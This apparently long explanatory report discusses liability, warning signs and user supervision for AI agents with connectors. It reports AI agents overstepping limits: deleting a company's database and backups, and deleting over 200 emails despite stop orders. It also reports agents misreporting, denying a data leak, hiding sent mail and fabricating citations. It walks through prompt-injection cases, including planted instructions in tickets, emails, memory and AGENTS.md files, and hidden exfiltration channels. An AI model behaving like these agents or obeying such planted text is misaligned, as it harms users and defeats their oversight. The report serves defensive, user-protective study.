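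This argument is older than AI agents. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Adams and Sasse studied passwords at a time when security departments tended to see staff as careless. They collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people at a technology company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down, partly because the rules required them to remember several and change them often. One employee who had to change his password every month said that was why he wrote it down.

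Adams and Sasse wanted rules that fit the way people work, but they also wanted users to get better explanations. They found that staff knew little about how attackers guess passwords, partly because security departments told them as little as possible, and that most staff took care when they saw a reason to.

Ten years later, Herley (2009) went further in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, arguing that people who ignore security advice are often acting rationally, because following it would burden them more than the attacks do. One of his examples is phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. Experts told users to inspect web addresses, and the advice became more complicated each time criminals adapted.

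Herley estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year. With 180 million adults online, that is 33 cents each, or less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each year uses time worth more than the average user's phishing losses, even if the advice works perfectly and banks refund no one.

He also did the calculation in time. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and he assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the mess. Spread over all users, that is 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes, or 164 times as long. Herley valued this time at twice the minimum wage:

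| | Cleaning up after phishing | Checking addresses for a minute a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per user per year | 2.22 minutes | 365 minutes |
| Yearly cost of that time, all US users | $96 million | $15.9 billion |

The gap is too wide for moderate errors in the figures to close, but some of the assumptions are questionable. Herley treats current losses as the most that advice could save, but those losses already reflect the care people take. If everyone stopped looking at web addresses, criminals would probably steal more. An average also doesn't show how unevenly the harm falls. People buy insurance against rare disasters even though the premiums exceed the average loss.

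The result also depends on whether the advice takes time every day. Spending ten minutes a year removing unused connectors would save as much time as it takes if it spared one user in 60 a ten-hour clean-up. Supervising an agent for a minute a day takes about six hours a year. If a serious failure takes up 60 hours of a user's time, supervision that prevented every such failure would break even only if one user in ten would otherwise have one each year. Herley's argument is therefore stronger against constant supervision than against limits that users set once.

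Herley's assumption that banks absorb almost all losses is the one that AI agents undermine most. In 2009 large US banks promised to refund unauthorised transfers, and federal rules limited a customer's loss to $50 if they reported it within two days. But Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that, under the same rules, a transfer is presumed to be authorised if the customer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what the customer intended. Someone whose agent overspends may have to bear the whole loss, so they have more reason to take care than Herley's phishing victims did.

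Herley asked experts to give less security advice, put the most important items first and take account of how often each harm occurs. He did not tell people to ignore the advice. Others used his work to argue about responsibility. Platt (2011), in *When Security Doesn’t Make Sense*, told fellow developers that they were at fault if they gave instructions they should have known users wouldn't follow. Schneier, in *Security Design*, wrote that "we must stop trying to fix the user" and that security should work whatever people do. He pointed out that people had spent two decades learning that links are there to click.

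### Privacy International and the duty to monitor

The campaign group Privacy International applies similar reasoning to connectors. Its *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* quotes warnings from Claude and ChatGPT. Both include instructions for users to monitor the agent, much like Anthropic's advice for Cowork. The ChatGPT warning also lists several safeguards, with the caveat that they do not eliminate all risks.

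Privacy International objects that this duty is very different from the companies' promise of a tool that takes care of everyday tasks. Someone who has to watch an agent sort their inbox might as well sort it themselves. The group also doubts that people will choose permissions carefully, because after years of cookie banners, many will tick whatever box stops the questions. It wants the industry to settle who bears the risk of letting agents change things in other services, perhaps before using that ability to sell products.

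The article overstates how much access connectors require. It says they need full access to a service, but some, such as xAI's Gmail connector, can request read-only permission. It also offers no evidence on how well people monitor agents. Still, the companies' own warnings support its main complaint, since in them the companies admit that their safeguards are incomplete and ask users to guard against the remaining risks. Users may also carry some of the legal risk, because OpenAI's standard warranties do not cover features with its "Elevated Risk" label.

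### What makers would have to do

Under this view, a new connector would start with the safest useful settings. For example, a mail connector could search and draft, but its tools for sending and deleting would stay off until the user needed them. OpenAI has shown with Lockdown Mode that a provider can enforce strict limits on a whole account, but the mode is optional, so it mostly protects people who already know they need it.

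Companies would also vet connectors before offering them. OpenAI does not do this for custom MCP apps, and Anthropic's verification falls short of a security audit. Proper vetting would be slow and expensive, particularly for a directory as large as Claude's, and some small developers might give up on listing their connectors. But one competent check of a connector could replace thousands of attempts by users who can't read code.

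If a connector changed, the provider would ask for fresh consent. This matters because read-only connectors can gain new powers, as PromptArmor found. But providers would have to ask sparingly, or they would waste the user attention that this view is meant to save. It makes sense to ask when a calendar connector gains the power to cancel meetings, but not when its developer fixes a spelling mistake.

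Finally, makers would compensate users for at least some of the losses that these protections failed to prevent. That would help victims and give makers a financial reason to prevent further losses. The UK has tried this with payment fraud.

### The UK's refunds for payment fraud

UK consumers lost £460 million in 2023 to authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. For instance, a caller might pretend to work for the bank's fraud team and persuade a customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. As in many attacks on agents, the criminal gets someone with genuine access to misuse it instead of breaking in.

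Refunds used to depend on a voluntary code. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible fraud victims, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. According to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*, firms can refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, deduct up to £100 from a refund and cap it at £85,000. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and eligible charities, but not payments abroad.

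The equal split gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that suddenly start collecting money from strangers, a pattern the victim cannot see. An equivalent rule for agents might divide a loss between the AI provider and the connector's developer.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rules, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). In the first year, the value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of all losses that victims recovered rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR's dashboard figure (2026) is higher, at 88% (£316 million over 18 months), because it includes only losses that qualify for a refund. Frontier Economics estimated that firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which is less than the fall in fraud.

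The rules' share of the fall is harder to measure, because they applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is consistent with liability changing behaviour, although the worst firms also had the most room to improve. Firms told Frontier Economics that the refund rules were an important reason for their investment. A separate policy of publishing each firm's fraud figures had little direct effect on prevention, which suggests that better labels and directories for connectors may achieve little unless connector makers also lose money when they make mistakes.

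Some of the fraud may have moved to payments abroad, where scam losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Refund rates varied between firms, from 21% to 94%, partly because firms recorded cases differently. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the PSR planned a formal consultation for December 2026 in response to such inconsistencies. The regulator also wants technology and phone companies to do more, since fraudsters use their services to reach victims. Makers of agents could likewise end up paying for scams that begin on someone else's platform.

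### Who pays when an agent makes the mistake

The UK's refund rules may not cover someone whose agent is tricked by a scam. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, an article from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text containing new bank details, and the agent pays. The bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by delegating it, which would rule out a refund under the rules for unauthorised payments. The rules on authorised push payment (APP) scams might not help either, because they describe a scam as deceiving a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived software.

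In a consultation that closed in October 2026, the UK Treasury asked how the rules on consent and liability should adapt to payments by AI agents, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority has since asked firms to consider whether they should accept such payments at all.

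Some companies' terms already place responsibility on the customer. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* describes terms from March 2026 under which the US retailer Target treats anything its Gemini-powered shopping agent buys as authorised by the customer. Customers can still return what they don't want, which limits the harm from a mistaken purchase. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The same article describes a bill, announced by two US senators in October, that would make companies liable when agents they build or run hack other systems. The bill would not obviously help a user whose agent bought the wrong flight.

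American Express plans to take on some of the risk by protecting eligible US cardholders when a registered agent departs from a purchase they approved, according to its *The next generation of commerce*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* calls the company the only credit card provider currently offering such protection, but American Express describes it as a future protection, so cardholders should check that it has begun before relying on it.

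In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, deleted the customer database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder blamed the whole industry and contacted lawyers. Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS all had a part in what happened. Each company in such a chain "controls a slice, none controls all of it", as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* puts it. A compensation scheme for agents would need to name one company that victims can claim from, and let the companies divide the bill afterwards.

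Disputes can arise even when one company makes both the assistant and the tool it connects to. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Own AI Agent Helps Businessman Sue Meta for $75,000* reports that Joe Thomas connected an agent running on Meta's own platform to his Facebook business pages. He says Facebook mistook the agent for a hacker and suspended the pages for about a week, costing him at least $25,000 in work. The court has not yet decided whether Meta is liable.

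### Objections to making companies responsible

Companies cannot know what every user meant. American Express says it may reject claims when the customer's request used subjective terms such as "best" or "really nice", so someone who asked for a really nice hotel and got a dull one might have no claim. Banks know even less. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that they may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many disputes will depend on who can prove what the user approved. That favours companies, which keep the logs, unless the rules require them to share those logs or to prove their case.

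This is a good objection to making providers pay for every disappointing result, but a weak one to safe defaults. A provider doesn't need to know what users are thinking to stop a connector from gaining new powers without their consent.

Another worry is that people will take less care if someone else covers their losses. There is little sign of this so far in the UK data. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and the share has fallen recently. But firms also told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply, so a low rejection rate does not prove that customers were careful. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the policy existed, and the rest could not have become less careful because of it. FF News reports that reimbursed victims feel more vigilant, but being defrauded could have that effect even without a refund. If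 carelessness did become a problem with agents, providers could copy the UK's deduction of up to £100 and its exception for gross negligence.

The most practical objection is that no vendor has eliminated prompt injection, and automated review by a separate model can miss attacks too. But the UK makes banks compensate scam victims even though banks can't stop every scam, so imperfect prevention does not rule out compensation. The total amount owed is a more serious difficulty. A single new attack might work against many thousands of accounts in the same week, and a volunteer who maintains a free MCP server could not refund even a few of the account holders. If only large companies could afford the liability, users might have fewer connectors to choose from.

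Compensation also works better for lost money than for leaked secrets. A refund can replace £500, but it can't make a medical letter private again, so even people with generous cover would have reason not to give an agent access to such letters.

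## Warning signs of a misbehaving tool and what to do about them

An agent's user is often the first person who could notice when it goes wrong, regardless of who bears the loss. A warning sign is something a user can observe that makes it more likely that a tool or agent is not doing what the user wanted. Most signs also have an innocent explanation, because agents often do tasks in strange but harmless ways. Some attacks produce no sign at all.

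Users can look for warning signs in five places: the conversation, the approval prompt, the activity record (the list of tool calls that many products keep), the connected account and the device. Where a sign appears largely determines whether the user can still prevent the harm. A user who sees an odd approval prompt can still reject the action, but an odd message in the Sent folder has already been sent.

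### Signs that can come before the harm

| Where to look | Sign | Likely cause | Innocent explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An answer pushes a link, product or payment the user didn't ask about | Instructions planted in a web page, an email or the assistant's memory | The product suits the task, or the task can't continue without paying | Look up the company separately, and don't pay through the link |
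| Conversation | The agent changes the subject or asks for sensitive information | Prompt injection | A form really does need the information | Work out which step of the task needs it |
| Conversation (saved memories) | A memory the user didn't write | A link or document that told the assistant to remember something | The assistant saved a preference from an earlier chat | Read the list in settings and delete what looks wrong |
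| Approval prompt | The action, recipient or account doesn't fit the request | Overreach, a mistake or prompt injection | The agent has added a step that people often want | Deny it and repeat the request in more specific words |
| Approval prompt or sign-in page | A new request to sign in or grant permissions | A connector with new tools, or a phishing link | The connection has expired or lacks a permission | Close the page and reconnect from the product's settings |
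| Activity record, during a run | A tool call the task didn't need | Overreach or prompt injection | The agent is searching widely | Pause the run and compare the call with the request |
| Device | An unfamiliar instruction file or altered settings | A website or downloaded project put it there | Many software projects include such files | Read it before an agent does |

Anthropic tells users to stop a task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, tries to reach unexpected resources or asks for sensitive information unprompted. Users can recognise these signs by comparing the conversation with the task. If an agent asks for a bank login while summarising a lease, the user can tell something is wrong without understanding prompt injection. A request for a passport number during a flight booking is less worrying, since airlines often need it.

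An unrequested recommendation is harder to judge because it may be sensible. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotional instructions in an assistant's memory. The prompts were usually hidden behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, some in health and finance.

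The effect can appear weeks after someone clicks the button. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief who has long forgotten the click asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, then commits the company to a contract worth millions based on its confident recommendation. Microsoft counted attempts and reports that their success varied between assistants and over time, so its figures don't show how many people now get skewed advice.

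Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories in their settings. An unfamiliar entry about a preference for short answers is probably harmless, but one that calls a company an authoritative source is suspicious. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation and give references. The user can open and judge the references, but the explanation is much less useful because the same model writes it with the same memory in its input.

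Approval prompts offer the best chance to prevent harm, but the action they describe may look helpful even when it goes beyond the user's request. Yan tested permission rules with a simulated day of errands in which the agent tried to add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget, and post publicly that the user was travelling. The user's task called for none of these. The scenario had no attacker, and a considerate human assistant might have suggested some of the same things. Users should therefore check whether their request called for the action, even if it seems useful.

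OpenAI also advises users to check which account an action will use before they approve it. Someone who has connected both a work and a personal mailbox could approve a good reply without noticing that it will go out from the wrong one. Denying a doubtful action usually does little harm, because the user can ask for it again. If they do approve it, "Allow once" is safer than the broader options, some of which also cover future actions through the same account.

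Sign-in requests are confusing because genuine ones can look alarming. If a user leaves out some permissions when connecting Google apps, ChatGPT displays a message that it needs all of them, and OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells the user to choose "Select all" on Google's page. A careful person could easily mistake this for a trick. A genuine request can also mean that a connector has gained new tools.

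Criminals exploit the same process. The FBI (2026) describes campaigns in which attackers posed as event planners and sent invitations with links to a malicious app that supposedly verified the target's identity. The consent page in such a scheme can be the provider's real one, so confirming that it belongs to Google is little evidence that the app is safe. It is safer to close the page, open the AI product's own settings and start the connection from there.

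Files on a computer can also carry instructions. Coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md and treat its contents as guidance. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security found a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for the agent to install malware and hand over session tokens, which let a thief use an account without its password. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it with Codex and Claude Code. They suspect that a website put the file in the folder, since websites can save some types of file there without a click.

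These precautions are mainly for people whose agents can open folders on their own computers. Forever Security advises them not to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and to read any instruction file they didn't write before an agent has access to it. People who use Claude Code should also check a project's settings for a proxy or web address they didn't set, because the agent may be sending its traffic through it. A clean virus scan doesn't prove that a file is safe. Google Cloud describes a harmful settings file, in a folder labelled as a coding challenge, that security engines failed to detect for several days.

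### Signs that appear only afterwards

A user who watches the activity record during a run may see the agent open a mailbox it doesn't need and stop the agent before any data leaves. Once the agent has sent data to an outside tool, the user can use the record to see what was sent, but not to prevent it.

Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes how ChatGPT leaked login details to a connected tool. The blogger connected ChatGPT's research feature to Linear, a project tracker, and to a custom MCP server, then asked for a table of open issues. Some of the Linear tickets contained planted instructions. ChatGPT collected a service's name and login details from several tickets and sent them to the custom server in a single search query. The server's two tools could only search and fetch, but a search query can itself send data out. The server's tool description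 also told the model to write like a caveman, and the model's queries followed that style, but real attackers are unlikely to leave such an obvious sign.

A pane beside the chat listed each step and the data sent, so a user who opened it could have seen the login details. But research runs often last more than ten minutes, and few people will watch one from start to finish. It is quicker to check only the calls to unfamiliar tools and to the web. Some extra data is normal, such as the details about a user's dog-walking business sent to the design app, but a password in a web search is a warning sign.

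Google's list of signs that someone else is using a Google Account is a good starting point for checking the connected account. It covers sent emails the user didn't write, deleted messages that aren't in Trash, unfamiliar activity in Drive, shared photo albums and purchases the user doesn't recognise. Google wrote the list with human intruders in mind, though. An agent that misuses access the user gave it doesn't need to sign in from a new device, so the absence of unfamiliar devices is little reassurance.

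| Where to look | Sign | Likely cause | Innocent explanation | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity record | A call contains data the task didn't require | Prompt injection, a dishonest tool or a careless agent | The product shares some context with apps by design | Ask whether the tool could have done its job without the data |
| Connected account | Sent mail the user didn't write | An agent acting on planted instructions, or overreach | A forgotten scheduled task, an automatic reply or a colleague with access | Compare the time with the agent's past runs |
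| Connected account | A new forwarding rule, filter or person with access to the mailbox | An attacker who wants lasting access | An old rule, or one the employer set up | Look up the address it forwards to |
| Connected account | Missing mail or files | Overreach or a mistake | The user or a colleague archived or moved them | Search the archive and Trash |
| Connected account | New shares, public posts or purchases | Overreach or prompt injection | A family member or colleague made them | Check who made the change, and when |

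Forwarding rules and filters deserve the most attention because they keep working after the agent has stopped. A rule that forwards mail to a stranger can leak it for months, and a filter that deletes messages can hide the security alerts that would reveal the problem. Google's *Gmail security tips* tells users to check the "Filters and Blocked Addresses" and "Forwarding and POP/IMAP" tabs in Gmail's settings, and to look under "Grant access to your account" for people they don't know.

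Scheduled tasks are a common source of false alarms. OpenAI lets people share some event-triggered tasks, and eligible recipients can schedule their own copy, which uses their own connected apps. Someone who scheduled a copy of a colleague's task in March may well be puzzled by a message it produces in June. Checking the task list should clear up the confusion in a minute or so, but a task the user can't explain is a warning sign.

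### Attacks with no visible sign

In September 2026 researchers at the security company Check Point published an attack on ChatGPT that showed the victim no warning signs. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that ChatGPT runs each account's code in an isolated environment, but these environments could all leave and read short notes in one internal OpenAI service. The attacker first had to reach the victim with a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to check that service during its next reply. ChatGPT found further instructions there, fetched email data through the victim's connected Gmail account, and left the data where the attacker could collect it. The victim saw only an ordinary answer to their question. OpenAI has since blocked this method of attack.

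Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes another hidden route, which let data pass from ChatGPT's isolated environment to the public internet without the user's approval. Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security* describes how the researchers demonstrated the flaw with a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results and asked for advice, the attacker's server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. Asked about this, the assistant confidently said it had shared nothing externally. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack.

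Asking an agent whether it has leaked anything is not a useful check, because the answer comes from the same model, which may have no information about what the code sent.

Security software on the user's computer may not catch data theft. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data* describes an attack, found by the security company Radware, that began with hidden instructions in an email. The theft took place entirely on OpenAI's servers, so it left no trace for the user and bypassed any firewall on their computer. A malicious mail connector can also copy messages to its author, as one has done, without creating a forwarding rule for the user to find.

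Sometimes the user's settings determine whether a warning sign is visible. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports research by Manifold Security in which another browser extension faked a click to get Claude's Chrome extension to read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had turned on "Act without asking".

Researchers staged all of these attacks except the dishonest connector, so the staged ones show what is possible but not how often it happens. Still, a user can't assume a session is safe because it looks normal. In both of Check Point's attacks, the user's best chance to avoid the theft came earlier, when they opened a prompt, shared conversation or custom assistant from a stranger. The attacks also couldn't have reached an account the user had never connected.

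### How much one sign means

Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 goes wrong, and that a particular sign appears in 60% of bad sessions and 2% of good ones. These figures are invented, but they make it possible to work out how worried a user should be on seeing the sign. In 100,000 sessions, the numbers would be:

| | Bad sessions | Good sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign appears | 60 | 1,998 | 2,058 |
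| No sign | 40 | 97,902 | 97,942 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 3% of the sessions with the sign (60 of 2,058) are bad, so someone who assumed an attack every time would be wrong about 97% of the time. The sign is 30 times as common in bad sessions as in good ones, but there are so many good sessions that the 2% with the sign far outnumber all the bad ones. Not seeing the sign is only moderately reassuring, since it lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,450.

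A quick check is still worthwhile. At 30 seconds each, checking all 2,058 sessions takes about 17 hours, or 17 minutes for each bad session among them. That is time well spent if catching a problem early saves a ten-hour clean-up, even if the check exposes only one bad session in ten. By contrast, a user who spent two hours changing passwords and reconnecting accounts after every sign would spend about 69 hours for each real problem. For a weak sign, it therefore makes sense to pause and check, and to change passwords and reconnect accounts only if the check finds a problem.

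Some signs are much stronger. Suppose a forwarding rule to an unknown address appears in 30% of bad sessions but in only 1 good session in 10,000. Among 100,000 sessions, about 30 bad ones and 10 good ones would have such a rule, so a session with the rule would be bad 75% of the time. That justifies acting at once. Two weak signs together can also be stronger evidence than one. If a second sign were as common as the first and unrelated to it, seeing both would raise the chance of trouble from 3% to about 47%. The true figure would be lower because real signs are seldom unrelated, as one odd but harmless step can easily produce several.

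The share of bad sessions could also be well below 1 in 1,000, at least for attacks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its original test set succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Cowork. But sessions can also go wrong through overreach and honest mistakes, which those tests didn't measure. If 1 session in 10,000 went wrong, the sign in the first example would mean trouble only 0.3% of the time, and users would spend nearly three hours on checks for each bad session they found. That is still less than a ten-hour clean-up, but it leaves much less room for checks that miss the problem.

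### What to do, in order

A user who sees a warning sign should stop the run before investigating, since a pause usually causes only a short delay. If the problem looks real, they should then disconnect the tool, revoke its access at the account provider, change exposed credentials, look for lasting changes, undo what they can, and report the problem. The order matters because an agent or attacker who still has access can interfere with the later steps.

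The first step is to stop the agent, because it can do damage faster than a person can object. Summer Yue, a Meta safety researcher, had asked her OpenClaw agent only to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but after she connected her larger, real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails despite her orders to stop.

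Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue thinks the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses a long conversation to make room for more. An early instruction can get lost in the process. Whether or not that was the cause, there was no attacker to detect, and weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox had made the agent look safe. The agent later apologised and promised that "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Such a promise does no more to restrain the agent than the original instruction did.

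A message telling the agent to stop works only if the model obeys it. Users can avoid relying on the model by pressing a stop button that ends the run, quitting the program, or shutting down the computer. Anyone who runs an agent on their own machine should find out how to stop it from wherever they are likely to be, and try this on a harmless task before connecting a real account. Closing the laptop may not stop a cloud agent. For example, Anthropic runs Cowork's scheduled tasks on its own servers, so they continue when the user's computer is off. If the stop control fails, revoking the agent's access through the account provider may stop it, and users can often do this from a phone.

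If money has moved, the next step is to call the bank, before doing any work on the connectors. The FBI (2025) advises victims of account takeover to request a recall or reversal as soon as they recognise the fraud, because acting quickly may reduce or eliminate the loss. If no money has moved, it is worth saving screenshots of the activity record, including the tool's name and the times of its calls. The user will need these to work out what the agent read and whom to tell.

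Disconnecting the tool stops the AI product from using it again. In ChatGPT, the "Disconnect" option is in the settings for apps or plugins. Disconnecting one account can leave others connected to the same app. If users can't tell which tool caused the problem, they should disconnect every tool that was active in the session, since a harmful tool can act through a trusted one.

The user should then revoke access at the account provider, because the provider may still hold the permission that the user granted at sign-in. Google lists every app with access to an account on its linked apps page, where the user can select an app and choose "Remove access". The FBI warns that changing the password does not end access obtained through a consent page. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes a partial exception, in which apps lose access to a user's mail when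 the password changes. The policy covers only certain products, so an app could keep its other access. Google's *Learn about linked apps* warns that an app may keep data the user has already shared even after access is revoked, and that the user has to go to the app's own website to delete it.

The user should revoke the agent's access before changing exposed credentials, because an agent that can still read the mailbox can also read password-reset messages. The user should then change any password or access key in the messages and files the agent opened, on every account that uses it. According to Forever Security, someone who finds a malicious instruction file should assume that the agent's session token has also leaked. If the file may have installed malware, it is safer to make these changes on another device, because the malware might record the new passwords.

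Next, the user should look for changes that remain after disconnecting the tool. In the mail account, these include forwarding addresses, filters, scheduled emails and changes to the recovery phone number or email address, which an attacker could use to get back in. In the AI product, they include scheduled tasks, saved memories and files. OpenAI notes that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete memories or saved files, so a planted memory can keep influencing answers long after the user removes the connector that introduced it.

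Users should wait until then to undo the damage, since a leftover filter could delete restored mail again. Trash folders should come first because many services empty them after a set time. Google also has recovery tools for missing emails and Drive files. Users can remove a share, but they can't take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. They may also need to follow up a sent message with an apology or a phone call. These repairs are best done by hand, because the same agent would need its access back to do them.

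The last step is to report the problem. At work, however, users should tell IT staff as soon as the run has stopped, because they may be able to see whether the same tool is connected to colleagues' accounts. Claude has an in-app feedback button for suspicious behaviour, and Google has a "Report this app" link on its page for each linked app. In the US, victims of online fraud can report it to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. A good report includes the time, the tool, the original request and the action that looked wrong, and leaves out private data. One user usually can't tell an agent's mistake from an attack on thousands of accounts, but a provider that receives similar reports from many users might be able to.

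## Whether people notice that a tool is misbehaving

Supporters of user supervision predict that informed people who can see a harmful action in time will usually catch it. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by giving people agents designed to misbehave.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built HAT-Lab, a platform where people do realistic office and everyday tasks with an agent that carries a hidden attack against them. They recruited 303 people online. Nearly nine in ten had a degree, and 39.3% worked in IT or another technical job. Each person did three of nine tasks, after a tutorial that encouraged them to concentrate on the work.

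| Task | What the agent did wrong |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spelled "University" as "Universität" because of hidden text in a job advert |
| Choose a job candidate | Favoured one candidate because of invisible text in a CV |
| Write a medical report | Miscalculated a depression score, so the patient seemed to be at high risk |
| Assess a programmer's code | Misjudged the code because of a planted comment |
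| Answer a question using the web | Switched off its own search and made up citations |
| Suggest a software package | Recommended a malicious package with a familiar-looking name |
| Book a medical appointment and a flight | Mentioned the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Deal with email | Sent personal information to a stranger, then deleted the evidence |
| Compare rides | Added $10 to one company's fare |

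Li and colleagues showed one group a single security notice at the start. A second group saw a small icon and warning with every reply. When the agent's output was suspicious, a third group saw a dialog box that they had to acknowledge before continuing. The researchers waited until after the tasks to ask whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing, then checked whether the person could describe the problem.

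In HAT-Lab, 8.6% of people noticed something with the one-time notice, and 2.7% identified it correctly. The persistent reminder raised noticing to 20.0%. The interrupting alert stopped people at the suspicious output, but still only 25.0% noticed something and 17.2% identified it correctly. A real product could show such an alert only if it had already detected the attack.

These figures fit better as shares of tasks than as shares of participants, which is how Li and colleagues present them. The paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. If 183 people did three tasks each, they had 549 chances to notice an attack, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. No whole number of people out of 183 or 101 gives that percentage. The other two percentages also match whole numbers of tasks if 60 people in each group did three tasks each. Counting by task would also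 explain why another table lists 85 people, or 28% of the participants, as having noticed an attack. On this reading, most people still noticed none of their three attacks, but the result is less extreme than "8.6% of participants" suggests.

The group sizes are another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to groups of similar size, but the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people. If they recruited the smaller groups separately, differences between the people in each group could explain some of the improvement.

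Participants also had little to lose, because the mailboxes and patients were invented. People might check their own bank payments more carefully. But someone at home will have had many harmless sessions before the first one in which a tool misbehaves, which could make them less careful than a volunteer in a 40-minute study. Every task contained an attack, so the study couldn't measure how often people would have reported a problem when there wasn't one.

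HAT-Lab is strong evidence that a general warning isn't enough to prepare users to supervise agents. Only 24% of those given the one-time notice noticed it. The study is weaker evidence about people who know what to look for, since none of the groups learned how agents go wrong.

### What there was to see

The interrupting alert helped far more in some tasks than in others. It raised the share of people who noticed the misbehavior from 9.8% to 50% in the web-search task and from 6.3% to 40% in the cover-letter task. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the ride comparison and from 9.3% to 15% in the email task.

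Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much work it takes to check the output. In the ride comparison, the attacker had poisoned the tool description of a service called QuickRide so that it told the agent to add $10 to the fare of a competitor, MetroHail. The user saw two plausible prices and a sensible recommendation, and could have caught the surcharge only by finding MetroHail's real fare. In the web-search task, a suspicious user could look up a citation and find that it didn't exist.

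If about 60 people saw the alert and split evenly between the three sets of tasks, each of these percentages comes from about 20 people. In that case, 15% would be three people and 50% would be ten. The gap is still large, but the exact percentages could easily change if the study were repeated.

The email task was harder still, because the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. The Sent folder is usually good evidence of what an agent did, but a user who checked it later would not have found the reply. Real attackers have good reason to hide their work like this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which a prompt injection counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary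 the user asked for.

Users could see so little in the ride and email tasks that the results mainly support better safeguards. The invented citations and the odd spelling of "University" weaken the case for supervision more, because people could see them and still missed them at least half the time.

### Six thinking patterns

From what participants wrote, Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thinking that led people to miss attacks:

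- They concentrated so hard on the task that they had no attention left for security.
- They checked the first few results and, if those were right, trusted the rest.
- They found the agent so useful that they accepted risks they knew about.
- They took a security warning as a sign of a well-made, trustworthy system.
- They assumed that an agent that performs well must also be safe, and let it judge for them.
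- They became less careful after good experiences.

Li and colleagues argue that these patterns reinforce one another. A useful agent saves people time, so they check less, and they trust it more after each apparent success. This is plausible, but their evidence for the sequence is a few comments from different people. Following the same users for several weeks would be a better test.

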